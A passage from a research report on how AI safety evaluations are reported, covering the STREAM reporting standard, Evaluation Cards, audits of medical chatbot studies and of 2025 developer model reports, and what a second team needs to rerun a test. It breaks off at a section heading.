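An auditor comparing many reports has to turn all this detail into grades. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for model reports that includes grading rules. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they expect it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

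| Group | Criteria | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would cause concern, an example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items, answer format, answer key, graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, safeguards, prompting and settings |
| Model performance | 3 | Score, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
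| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk, and how the developer reached them |

No evaluation has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders and three only to a grader model. Another three apply if the report has a human baseline, and two if it doesn't. An evaluation with a grader model therefore has 23 applicable criteria with a human baseline and 22 without one. The grader criteria don't apply to multiple-choice tests, which leaves 20 with a baseline and 19 without.

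Each criterion has a list of minimum details and a further list for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it contains all the minimum details and "all or most" of the others, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 if it lacks any minimum detail, however many of the others it has. Raters score each evaluation in a model report separately, except on results interpretation, which they score once for the whole report.

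Only the contents of the report count toward the score. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the model report leaves them out, the report fails the criteria on human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't overlook any of it. They make an exception for sensitive details that an independent party has seen and vouched for. They also let a team name an open-source scaffold, such as the ReAct agent in Inspect, instead of describing it.

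### The criteria on elicitation and automated grading

The broadest elicitation criterion covers what the team did to bring out the model's full abilities. The table applies it to the 200-request refusal test, with invented wording for each detail.

| Level | Detail | Wording that would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | How the team prompted the model | "We sent each request as a single message" |
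| Minimum | Sampling strategy | "One reply per request" |
| Minimum | Whether the model had tools | "No tools" |
| Minimum | Whether there was a scaffold | "No scaffold" |
| Minimum, if applicable | Any fine-tuning for the test | Nothing needed |
| Full credit | How the team designed the prompts | "We used the public app's system prompt unchanged" |
| Full credit | Example prompts | The system prompt and one request |
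| Full credit | List of tools | Already covered by "no tools" |
| Full credit | Description of the scaffold | Already covered by "no scaffold" |
| Full credit | Limits on time or tokens | "At most 1,024 tokens per reply" |
| Full credit | Sampling parameters | "Temperature 0.7" |
| Full credit, if applicable | Data or methods used for fine-tuning | Nothing needed |

Four short phrases are enough for half a point. Six of the full-credit details apply to this test, so under the "all or most" rule a rater could give the full point for elicitation to a report that left out only the temperature. A rerun needs that setting because temperature can greatly change how often a model gives harmful help, as in the earlier example with "Sorry" and "Sure".

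To meet the minimum for the criterion on automated grading, a report has to briefly describe the grading instructions, or give examples of them, and explain how the grader reached its judgements, for instance by comparing each reply with a reference answer. For full credit, the report also has to show an example of the grader's prompt, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, and state whether the grader scored each reply more than once and, if so, how the team combined the scores. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, the team prints its instructions to the grader and takes the median of five scores.

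For the refusal test, this sentence would probably earn half a point: "The grader marked a reply as harmful if it gave usable help with the request, and as a refusal if not, without comparing it with a reference answer." A team rerunning the test still wouldn't know what the grader was told about replies that apologise and then give part of the requested help.

Two related criteria cover which model did the grading and whether anyone checked its judgements. Naming the grader as "GPT-4o" meets the minimum for the first, although STREAM's reporting template has a field for the version. A team that never compared its grader with people or another grader can still get full credit for the second by explaining why, which is reasonable for a standard that scores only reporting. None of these criteria explicitly covers the grader's temperature or token limit, which is a bigger gap for reruns.

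### Which criteria a rerun needs

McCaslin and colleagues consider every criterion necessary for outsiders to "understand, scrutinize, and replicate an evaluation", but many of the criteria help only with the first two. For example, a forecast of how much the model will improve in the next six months may be very useful to a regulator, but it doesn't help a team rerun the test.

| Group | Needed for a rerun | Needed to interpret the result |
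| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | None | All 3 |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | Number and selection of items; answer format and scoring; who the human graders were; how they worked; identity of the grader model; how it worked | Origin and checking of the answer key; agreement between human graders; checks on the grader model |
| Model elicitation | All 3 | None |
| Model performance | Summary score; uncertainty and number of runs | Results under other conditions |
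| Baseline performance | None | All 5 |
| Results interpretation | None | All 5 |
| Total | 11 | 17 |

Some of these could go in either column. The example item is in the right-hand column because a single question shows readers how hard the test is, but a rerun needs every question. STREAM does not require the full set of questions, the code or the logs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the model version, scaffold or test may be private.

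The refusal test has a grader model and no human baseline, so 22 criteria apply to it. Nine are about rerunning the test and 13 are about interpreting its results. In a simple average, the interpretation criteria would make up 59% of the score.

### The Evaluation Cards flag and other formats

The reproducibility flag in *Evaluation Cards*, described earlier, is raised if even one field is missing, such as the temperature or the token limit, and the tool then lists whatever is missing. The tool doesn't check for the random seed, the hardware or any other setting that affects whether identical inputs give identical outputs. Few users of a company's API could report the hardware, but these details can matter for a downloaded model.

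The flag could mislead readers in two ways. Some newer models don't let users set a temperature, so a complete record may leave that field empty, and the tool will flag it unless the database accepts an entry such as "not adjustable". The tool also checks the database record instead of the original report, so if a report gives the temperature but nobody copied it into the database, the tool counts it as missing.

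A second signal measures how complete a benchmark's documentation is, using an unweighted average over 28 fields. STREAM also has 28 criteria, but their contents are different. By design, *Evaluation Cards* gives no letter grades, pass marks or rankings.

Three other formats overlap with these. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on context, such as who the evaluators were, what access they had and who paid them, and scores nine components from 0 to 2. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary to publish wherever people access a model. The summary lists each benchmark with its metric, its score without worked examples in the prompt, and its score under any other prompting method. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, to document an evaluation method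 independently of any model's results.

### Two invented reports

Suppose two teams each run their own version of the 200-request evaluation and publish a report.

Report A is a long chapter in a model report. It prints all 200 requests, the system prompt, the dated model version, the settings and the version of the grader model. It also explains the threat, compares the score with earlier models and discusses disagreements within the team. It omits only the grader's prompt, which the team summarises in a sentence like the one above.

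Report B is half a page long. It gives the dated model version, the score, the name of the grader model and one typical request with its reply. It briefly compares the result with the previous model's and explains how this affected the decision to release. It also links to a public repository containing the requests, the code, both prompts, every setting and a log of every reply and judgement.

This is how a rater might score them under STREAM.

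| Criterion | Report A | Report B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of items | 1 | 1 |
| Answer format and scoring | 1 | 1 |
| Identity of the grader model | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grading process | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model version | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Elicitation | 1 | 0 |
| Summary score | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | 1 | 0 |
| The 13 criteria for interpretation | 13 | 2 |
| Total out of 22 | 21.5 | 6.5 |

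Report A scores 98% and Report B scores 30%, but only Report B's evaluation can be rerun. Report A leaves out its grading prompt, so a second team would have to write its own. That could change the evaluation's score a lot, as in the earlier experiment with 12 grading prompts.

The average has some use, since a regulator who wants to know what the test means for public safety would learn far more from Report A. But the 98% doesn't measure whether the evaluation can be rerun.

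### Three possible remedies

One remedy is to make some items essential and fail any report that lacks one. STREAM already has a strict rule of this kind, since McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion. Both reports would fail, Report B partly because it lacks forecasts and a statement about disagreements. A better list for this purpose is the seven parts of an evaluation set out at the start, from the model version to the scoring rule. Each part needs its own check, so that a report can't pass by describing elicitation well but omitting the temperature. With this list, Report A fails because of the grader, and Report B fails because most of the seven parts are only in its repository.

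Counting linked material would fix that, but it would only raise Report B's average from 30% to 41%, by adding half a point for the grader's identity and a full point each for the grading process and elicitation. Report B would still get nothing for uncertainty, because the team never calculated any, or for safeguards, because the code shows that the team used the public model but not what protections it had. Report B passes and Report A fails, which is the right result, only when both remedies are applied.

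Linked material makes more work for raters. A repository can change after someone has scored it, so raters need to record the exact version. They also need a rule for details that are hard to find. For example, a team's code may never set the temperature because a software library supplies a default. A reader might search for an hour without finding the number, but the code may still rerun correctly with the same version of the library, so the temperature should probably count as reported for the purpose of rerunning. The single-document rule makes more sense for items needed to interpret a score, because a policymaker shouldn't have to read code to find out what the score means. An audit could apply a different rule to each kind of item.

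The third remedy is to publish the result for every item and no total. Each item could be labelled "in the report", "in a linked file" or "missing". A team planning a rerun would see that Report A lacks the grading prompt. This also avoids a weakness of essential items, under which Report A gets the same "fail" as a one-sentence report. The drawback is that a model report with eight evaluations like this one would have 141 grades (17 for each evaluation and five for the report as a whole), and many readers would just add them up.

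### Summary scores in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about total quality scores since at least the 1990s. In 1999, Jüni and colleagues used 25 quality scales to sort the same trials into high and low quality. The trials compared a newer form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an older one. With six of the scales, the newer form was better only in the low-quality trials. With seven, it was better only in the high-quality trials, and with the other 12 the quality rating made little difference. A reviewer could therefore reach the opposite conclusion by choosing a different scale. The total scores were not significantly associated with the size of the benefit, but one item was. The benefit appeared 35% larger on average in trials where the people assessing the outcome knew which drug each patient had received. Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should assess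 each relevant feature of a trial separately.

The choice of scale also affects which studies count as high quality in cancer research. *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* reports that a review of head and neck cancer had from 2 to 14 comparisons from high-quality studies, depending on the scale.

These scales mostly measured how well researchers designed and ran their trials, so the evidence applies only indirectly to scores for reporting. But any total depends on which items it includes and how much each one counts, and many minor items can outweigh a crucial one, as they outweigh the grading prompt in Report A.

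In their letter *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000) agreed that readers should be critical of how much checklists differ, but called the comparison unfair to the groups that had developed them. The comparison used the 1991 version of their own list, which they had since changed. McCaslin and colleagues also intend to keep revising STREAM, so a score needs to come with the version of the standard that produced it.

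The best argument for totals is that they help track change across many reports. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, had a language model score 21,041 trial reports against the same CONSORT items. Average adherence was 27.3% for trials published from 1966 to 1990, 33.9% for the 1990s and 57.0% for 2010 to 2024. That trend would be hard to see in more than thirty separate lists of percentages. However, the total hides large differences between items. Across the whole set, 95.9% of reports gave the trial's scientific background, but only 2.2% said where to find the protocol. A total seems fine for comparing one year's safety reports with the next year's, provided the items stay the same and the individual results are also available. But it is a poor way to decide whether a particular evaluation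 can be rerun.

### When raters disagree

McCaslin and colleagues wanted independent raters to reach similar scores in most cases. They asked for specific facts, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking vaguely how a team had developed its test. They then had five raters score two recent model reports with a draft of the standard, and clarified its wording in response to the raters' feedback. The paper gives no figure for how often the five raters agreed, so readers can't tell how far two raters' scores might differ.

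Raters can easily disagree about phrases like "briefly describe" and "all or most". One rater might give Report A half a point for its one-sentence summary of the grading instructions, while another might decide that the summary describes no real rubric and give it 0. Auditors should publish their agreement for each criterion, preferably using a weighted kappa that treats a half-point difference as less serious than a full-point difference.

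Disagreements like this hardly affect an average, because half a point on one of 22 criteria changes it by 2.3 percentage points. They matter much more with essential items, where one mistake can change whether a report passes. Suppose a report contains all seven essential items, and a rater recognises each one 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the report passes only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Essential items therefore need two raters, and someone should recheck the report before failing it.

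### Automated raters

A language model can score far more reports than people can. Srinivasan and colleagues first tested four models on 50 trial reports that people had already labelled. They gave each model a whole paper and one checklist item at a time, and asked for its reasoning, a verdict of "met" or "not met", and its confidence. GPT-4 got the most verdicts right, at 84%, and GPT-4o mini got 81%. The researchers used GPT-4o mini for the full set because it offered a better balance of speed and accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates below, was 0.86 out of a possible 1.

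GPT-4o mini's most common mistake was missing items that papers had reported. It found only 77% of them, though when it marked an item as reported, it was right 97% of the time. For every 100 reported items, it would therefore count about 79, including two or three that papers hadn't reported, and make adherence look about a fifth lower than it was. Under the essential-items rule, a report containing all seven items would pass only about 16% of the time if the model missed items independently at this rate.

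Srinivasan and colleagues reduced these errors by keeping only the verdicts the model gave with high confidence. These made up 91% of the total, and 92% of them were correct on the labelled papers. This works well for a broad survey, but an auditor checking whether one report includes its grading prompt can't skip the question when the model is unsure.

Human reviewers also checked 2,210 of the model's verdicts from 70 papers in the full set. They judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues' discussion mentions 91.7% agreement with experts, which counts the partly correct verdicts as agreement. The reviewers judged the model's answers instead of scoring the papers from scratch, which may have made them more lenient. On ten papers that two people checked, their kappa was 0.64, so some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement between people.

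The model had particular trouble with items about events that may never have happened. If a paper didn't mention any changes to the trial, the model often treated it as having failed to report them. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four items for this reason: interim analyses, changes to the methods, changes to the outcomes, and reasons for ending the trial. They acknowledge that this probably makes the model's performance look somewhat better than it is. In future they plan to ask first whether the event occurred and then whether the paper reported it. That should help when a paper mentions the event in passing, but the first question can't be answered when the paper doesn't mention it at all. The two teams that scored the COVID-19 and osteopathy trials by hand had the same difficulty.

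Many STREAM items apply only to some evaluations, such as those on fine-tuning for the test, training for graders and the handling of ambiguous questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that raters often won't notice when a report leaves out an item that applied, so the omission may not affect the score. GPT-4o mini tended to fail an item that the report didn't mention, whereas under STREAM such an item can easily pass. For essential items, the only safe rule is to require an explicit statement, such as "no scaffold" or "no retries".

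A model could still save auditors a lot of time by finding and quoting the passage that satisfies each essential item. A person could confirm the quotations quickly and search by hand only for the items the model didn't find. The model should preferably come from a company whose reports aren't being scored. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders favour answers from their own model family, and this bias might extend to reports about those models.

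If developers published their settings in a standard data format, a program could check for each one without interpreting any prose. *Evaluation Cards* works this way, but its program still has to recognise when different names refer to the same thing. In samples of 200 names of each kind, it correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

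## What audits have found

Medical researchers have audited hundreds of studies that test chatbots on health questions, and these audits are the closest precedent for auditing safety evaluations. Both kinds of study involve sending prompts to a model and grading its replies, so rerunning them requires much the same details. Audits of safety evaluations are rarer, and the largest one scored database records instead of the documents behind them.

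### Health studies that test chatbots

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies found by searching three databases in October 2023. All but two tested ChatGPT. Only one of the 137 studies fully described the model version, and none gave the full settings. Two reported the temperature, three reported the token length, and 36 reported none of the model characteristics on the reviewers' list.

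Of the studies that used ChatGPT, 59 gave the model number, 3.5 or 4. Counting that as a version would raise the share of studies reporting one from 0.7% to 43%. The strict rule, which doesn't count it, is the right one for reruns because they need the dated version.

The same studies were better at reporting prompts. Ninety-three (68%) published their prompts in full, and 65 (47%) published the chatbot's full replies. But only 48 gave the number of queries, and in 89 the investigators graded the replies by their own opinion, without a reference source. A second team could therefore ask the same questions in about two thirds of the studies, but it would have to guess which model to ask and often what had counted as a good answer.

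The radiology audit, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, covers 246 studies published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers checked the studies for reporting items taken from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. Three reviewers extracted the data independently, after a trial on 29 papers in which they agreed 97% of the time.

A third audit concerns tumour boards, the meetings at which hospital specialists decide how to treat cancer patients. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, most of which compared a model's recommendations with a real board's decisions. Three fully specified parameters such as temperature. The reviewers rated the other 28 as partial, which was generous because most of these left out settings that directly affect how much the output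 varies. One reviewer rated each study and a second checked the ratings, using an unvalidated framework that the team had devised.

| Detail reported | Health advice (137 studies) | Radiology (246 studies) | Tumour boards (31 studies) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model version | 0.7% | 27.6% | No separate score |
| Date of the test | 39.4% | 35.8% | No separate score |
| Prompts | 67.9% (full text) | 41.1% (full text) | 74.2% (full text or enough detail) |
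| Settings | 1.5% (temperature) | 16.7% (one question about six settings) | 9.7% (all parameters) |
| Number of queries | 35.0% | 22.8% | No separate score |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Konzmann and colleagues counted a prompt as reported if it was described in enough detail, while the radiology team required the full text. Including the other 33% of radiology studies that gave examples of their prompts would have raised the radiology figure to 74%, the same as for tumour boards. The radiology figure for settings is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 41 studies in the abstract and 34 in the text.

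A rerun needs the version, the full prompts and the settings. At most 41 of the 246 radiology studies can have reported all three, because only 41 reported the rarest one. If studies reported each detail independently of the others, about five would have reported all three (0.276 × 0.411 × 0.167 = 1.9%). The true number is probably between five and 41, because authors who are careful about one detail tend to be careful about the others.

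The number of queries is harder to interpret. Of the 56 radiology papers that reported it, 51 came from teams that had asked their questions more than once. The other 190 papers don't mention it, and many of those teams presumably asked once and saw nothing to report. The CONSORT raters had the same difficulty with interim analyses. Nine of the 51 papers with repeated queries didn't explain how the answers were combined, so a second team couldn't calculate the score in the same way.

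Only nine of the 31 tumour-board studies tested whether a model gave the same answer to the same query. In one study of 362 breast cancer patients, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while in another on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. If a study ran each query only once, readers can't tell how consistent the model's answers were.

In the radiology audit, reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM appeared on 25 July 2024. The share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and the shares reporting each of the other details needed for a rerun did not change significantly. Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025) also used TRIPOD-LLM in a smaller review of 23 kidney disease studies, *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, and found that descriptions of prompting often left out details.

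These rates probably don't apply to AI developers. Huo and colleagues point out that clinicians wrote most of the health studies and may not have had access to machine-learning expertise. Many of them also probably used the ChatGPT website, which doesn't show the temperature. A developer testing its own model can look up every setting, so lack of access wouldn't explain a missing temperature in its report.

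### Three model reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues published the most detailed audit of developers' own safety evaluations in October 2025. They applied STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, to the chemical and biological benchmarks in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers weren't trying to satisfy it.

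For most of the evaluations, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion, noted the relevant passages and wrote a short rationale. Only one analyst did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because time was short. All three authors then reviewed every judgement together, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

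The last step is a useful addition to the methods of the medical reviews because a company can point to a passage that the raters missed, which is the most likely mistake in a document of more than a hundred pages. One weakness of the procedure is that all three raters had helped to write STREAM. They knew what each criterion meant, but outsiders using only the written rules might score the same reports differently. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their assessments, and they do not report how often the two analysts agreed before discussion.

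| Model report | Evaluation | Applicable criteria | At least partly satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported evaluation, part of LAB-Bench | 23 | 11 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported evaluations, on virology and weapons knowledge | 19 | 5 (26%) |

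These percentages count partly satisfied criteria as fully satisfied, so they are higher than STREAM scores would be. If partial reporting earned half a point, ProtocolQA would score between 28% and 55%.

The companies often left out different things, so each could have improved its report by including details that the others gave. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one.

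No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. One of these covers elicitation and matters most for a rerun. As in the refusal-test example, four short phrases can be enough for half a point, but a report that leaves out any of the four gets nothing. Reed and colleagues say that many model reports do include some basic information about elicitation, so the zero means that every evaluation lacked at least one basic detail, and possibly only one. Even one missing detail is enough to stop a second team from rerunning the test from the model report alone.

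Some of the other omissions wouldn't prevent or delay a rerun. If a report doesn't state how many questions a public benchmark has, readers can find the number in the benchmark's own paper, which often gives human scores too. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

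For private tests, readers have no other paper to consult. Anthropic's report described its 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them. It gave no example, so readers can't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight companies by the research group Epoch AI, found that public benchmarks were the most common type of biological test in recent model reports, and that the methods and results of the other tests were often very opaque.

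Reed and colleagues chose companies that were among the most open about these tests. Some others had published no report on their main model, or too little to score, so an average over the whole industry would have been lower. The audit covers only chemical and biological risks, and it leaves out uplift trials and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It is now more than a year old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were getting more detailed, but the three reports they audited all came from one spring, so they can't show a trend.

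### What the 96.5% in Evaluation Cards measures

In June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* used software to check 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the few settings on its reproducibility list, and 96.5% lacked at least one. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the results from agent tests included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

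The share of safety evaluations that omit these details may differ from 96.5%, because most of the collection seems to consist of capability benchmarks. Safety is one of 18 categories, and a single test of general knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro, supplies about 5% of the results. *Evaluation Cards* gives no separate figure for missing settings in safety tests.

The safety benchmarks in the collection are probably not the tests that matter most in model reports. Developers often run private tests of dangerous capabilities, for which nobody else has results. But only 0.8% of the safety benchmarks have results solely from the model's developer, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks. If the collection held many of these private tests, the share for safety should be much higher.

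The other problem is that the software checks only the database, not the original sources. The records come from evaluation software output, scraped leaderboards and volunteers. The appendices to *Evaluation Cards* trace two records through the system. One is a result by the company Writer for the model Kimi K2 Thinking. It includes the name and version of the evaluation software, the dataset and the exact time, but the field for generation settings is empty. The record doesn't show whether Writer published the temperature elsewhere.

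The second record has scores for a dated version of GPT-4o from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. It lists both the version of HELM's software and the platform that served the model as "unknown". HELM publishes the settings and raw replies behind many of its scores, so somebody could probably fill in some of these gaps from the source.

Sometimes a paper has no temperature to report because none was specified. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used each provider's default settings to observe models as people normally use them. An empty temperature field would be accurate for this study, but a second team couldn't be sure of matching the setting, since defaults can change.

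Developers also look worse than independent evaluators in the database. It holds results from both the developer and an independent evaluator for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the independent records contain 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for the developers' records. *Evaluation Cards* takes this as a sign that the reporting gap is worse when developers report their own results. That may be true, but some model reports do state a token limit, so a rate of exactly zero is suspicious. A likelier explanation is that the developers' scores were entered into the database without the text around them.

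The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the 28 documentation fields filled in. This mostly reflects how many benchmarks have a standard description, which software writes from published papers and data pages. The software has described 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median falls among those without a description. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description have an average of 93% of the fields filled in, compared with 11% for those without. A benchmark with an excellent paper could still score 11% if the software hasn't described it.

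The appendix on limitations acknowledges that the database is a growing collection rather than a census, and that results outside it are likely to differ systematically from those inside. The main text makes the stronger claim that the gaps are "properties of the public reporting record". Any other platform that used the same sources would have the same gaps, but a team trying to rerun an evaluation can also read the original paper. Someone could test the claim by drawing a few hundred of the flagged results at random and searching the original documents for the missing settings. Until somebody does this, the 96.5% is best read as the share of results that nobody could rerun from the database alone.

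### When organisations report different scores

*Evaluation Cards* also compares the scores different organisations reported for the same model on the same benchmark. In 181 cases, at least two organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or more than five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. Such gaps would be expected if teams used different prompts, scaffolds or settings without reporting them.

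However, these cases are a tiny and probably unusual part of the collection. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Disagreement falls from 51.9% to 7.2% when counted as a share of all those pairs, presumably because in most of them the parties had used different metrics and their results could not be compared.

The five-point limit also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, getting two more right raises the score by 6.7 points, which could easily happen when the same team runs the same test twice. On a test with thousands of questions, a three-point gap could clearly indicate different settings, but the software wouldn't flag it.

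Some of the gaps may come from comparing different models or benchmarks. One of the biggest is for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones. The software misidentifies benchmarks even more often than models. According to the appendix, such mix-ups could inflate the number of disagreements. If two sizes of Llama were listed under one name, the gap would still be due to poor reporting, but of the model version rather than the temperature.

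### Which dangers companies test for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). One of the index's indicators summarises what eight companies had published about testing their main models for dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
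| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Described | Described | Described | Described |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Described | Described | Not mentioned | Described |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Mentioned without details | Described | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) and Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | No tests described | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

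Three of the eight companies had published no test in any of the four areas, so a checklist would have nothing to score. An audit that averages adherence over published evaluations leaves these companies out, so a company can lower the average by publishing one poorly described test but not by publishing nothing.

The indicator contains some facts that a second team could use. It records that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final chemical and biological tests on the model version they released, and that Google left out two tasks from a test of AI research because they needed internet access. Mostly, though, it records which kinds of information a report contains. For Anthropic's biological tests, it lists an "environment and elicitation setup", with examples such as tools and extended thinking. A report can easily include this kind of information but omit specific details. When Reed and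 colleagues looked for particular elicitation details in Anthropic's previous report, they found that every test lacked at least one.

The two audits also seem to contradict each other about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Future of Life Institute says that Google gave human and expert baselines for its chemical and biological tests, while Reed and colleagues found that Google compared the model only with other Gemini models. Google may have revised the document between the two audits, or the Institute may have counted the experts who assessed the model's open-ended answers as a baseline. A disagreement like this is easy to resolve when auditors quote the passage behind each judgement, as Reed and colleagues' analysts had to do.

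The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and covered nine companies. According to the Index, OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of external testers. The Institute graded risk assessment at C+ for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, D− for xAI, and F for Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each grade combines six indicators, so a company could raise its grade by testing for more dangers without describing any test well enough for others to rerun it.

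### Reporting in late 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Reed and colleagues' audit on newer model reports, so there is no adherence figure for late 2026. Other recent audits cover simpler questions. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked for tests related to child sexual abuse material in the public documents of 14 image and video generators. Several popular systems, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card. Among the model cards that did exist, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections specifically about child safety.

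*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched the cards of downloadable models for words related to safety. Whether a card contained them depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity. The safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any evaluation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four products in the AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents, had their own system cards. In these cases, a rater with a checklist would have had little or nothing to score.

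Even when a developer describes its tests, a second team may have details to work out before rerunning them. One example is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which compares a new model, Beam, with 12 other models on biological tests, among other things. The table applies some of the rerun criteria to the report's general description of how the team ran the biological tests. It is an illustration, not a score for the report, because a proper audit would also search the rest of the document and any linked files.

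| Part of the evaluation | Description | What a second team would have to look up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test items | The full benchmark each time | Whether the benchmark is public, and which edition the team used |
| Token limit | 65,536 tokens per call | Nothing |
| Reasoning effort | The highest available for each model | What that was for each model at the time |
| Other sampling settings | "Recommended" settings for each model | The recommendations, as they stood on the day of the test |
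| Number of runs | Three | Nothing |
| Grader for refusals | "A frontier model as a judge" | The judge's name, version and instructions |

Two of the six descriptions are complete. The phrase about recommended settings gives a second team a place to look, but a developer can revise its recommendations after the test. The description of the grader is a bigger obstacle to a rerun, because a grader's instructions alone can greatly change a score. Under STREAM, a rater who found no more detail than this would have to mark the criterion on the grader's identity as failed.

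Some academic teams report much more. *ChemGuard-MS* (November 2026) tested whether models would help with dangerous chemicals. The team sent questions about 300 compounds to 22 models through the reseller OpenRouter and collected the replies between 24 and 28 June. Each model got four tasks per compound, which gave 26,400 records. The paper reports a temperature of zero and lists the model identifiers, software versions and call settings in supplementary tables. It also states that the totals include 340 empty answers, so a second team would know how to treat its own.

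The test dates are also useful because, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a publication date can't replace them. In this case, the paper appeared about five months after the team collected the replies. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends that authors record whether they got the same result after a provider's update, which few teams could do without budgeting for a second round of tests.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a September paper on finding unsafe replies by asking the same question repeatedly, reports both its settings and what the team didn't control or record. It prints the system prompt and gives the temperature (0.2) and the token limit (768). It also explains that the software added an instruction to turn off one model's reasoning, even in the condition with no safety prompt. A reader who saw only the label "no safety prompt" would have left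 that instruction out of a rerun. Top-p and several other settings followed the provider's defaults, and the team had no record of each model's exact revision, the precision of its weights or the hardware. Disclosing these gaps is just as useful, because if a rerun gives a different score, the second team knows which differences to suspect first.

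## Whether a complete report means the evaluation can be rerun

A high checklist score is a good sign for a second team only if well-reported studies are easier to rerun. Researchers have tested this in machine learning and neighbouring fields by trying to repeat published work, at first by hand and more recently with AI agents. A full description helps, but attempts to repeat well-documented studies sometimes fail, and poor documentation doesn't always prevent a successful repeat.

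### Two early attempts

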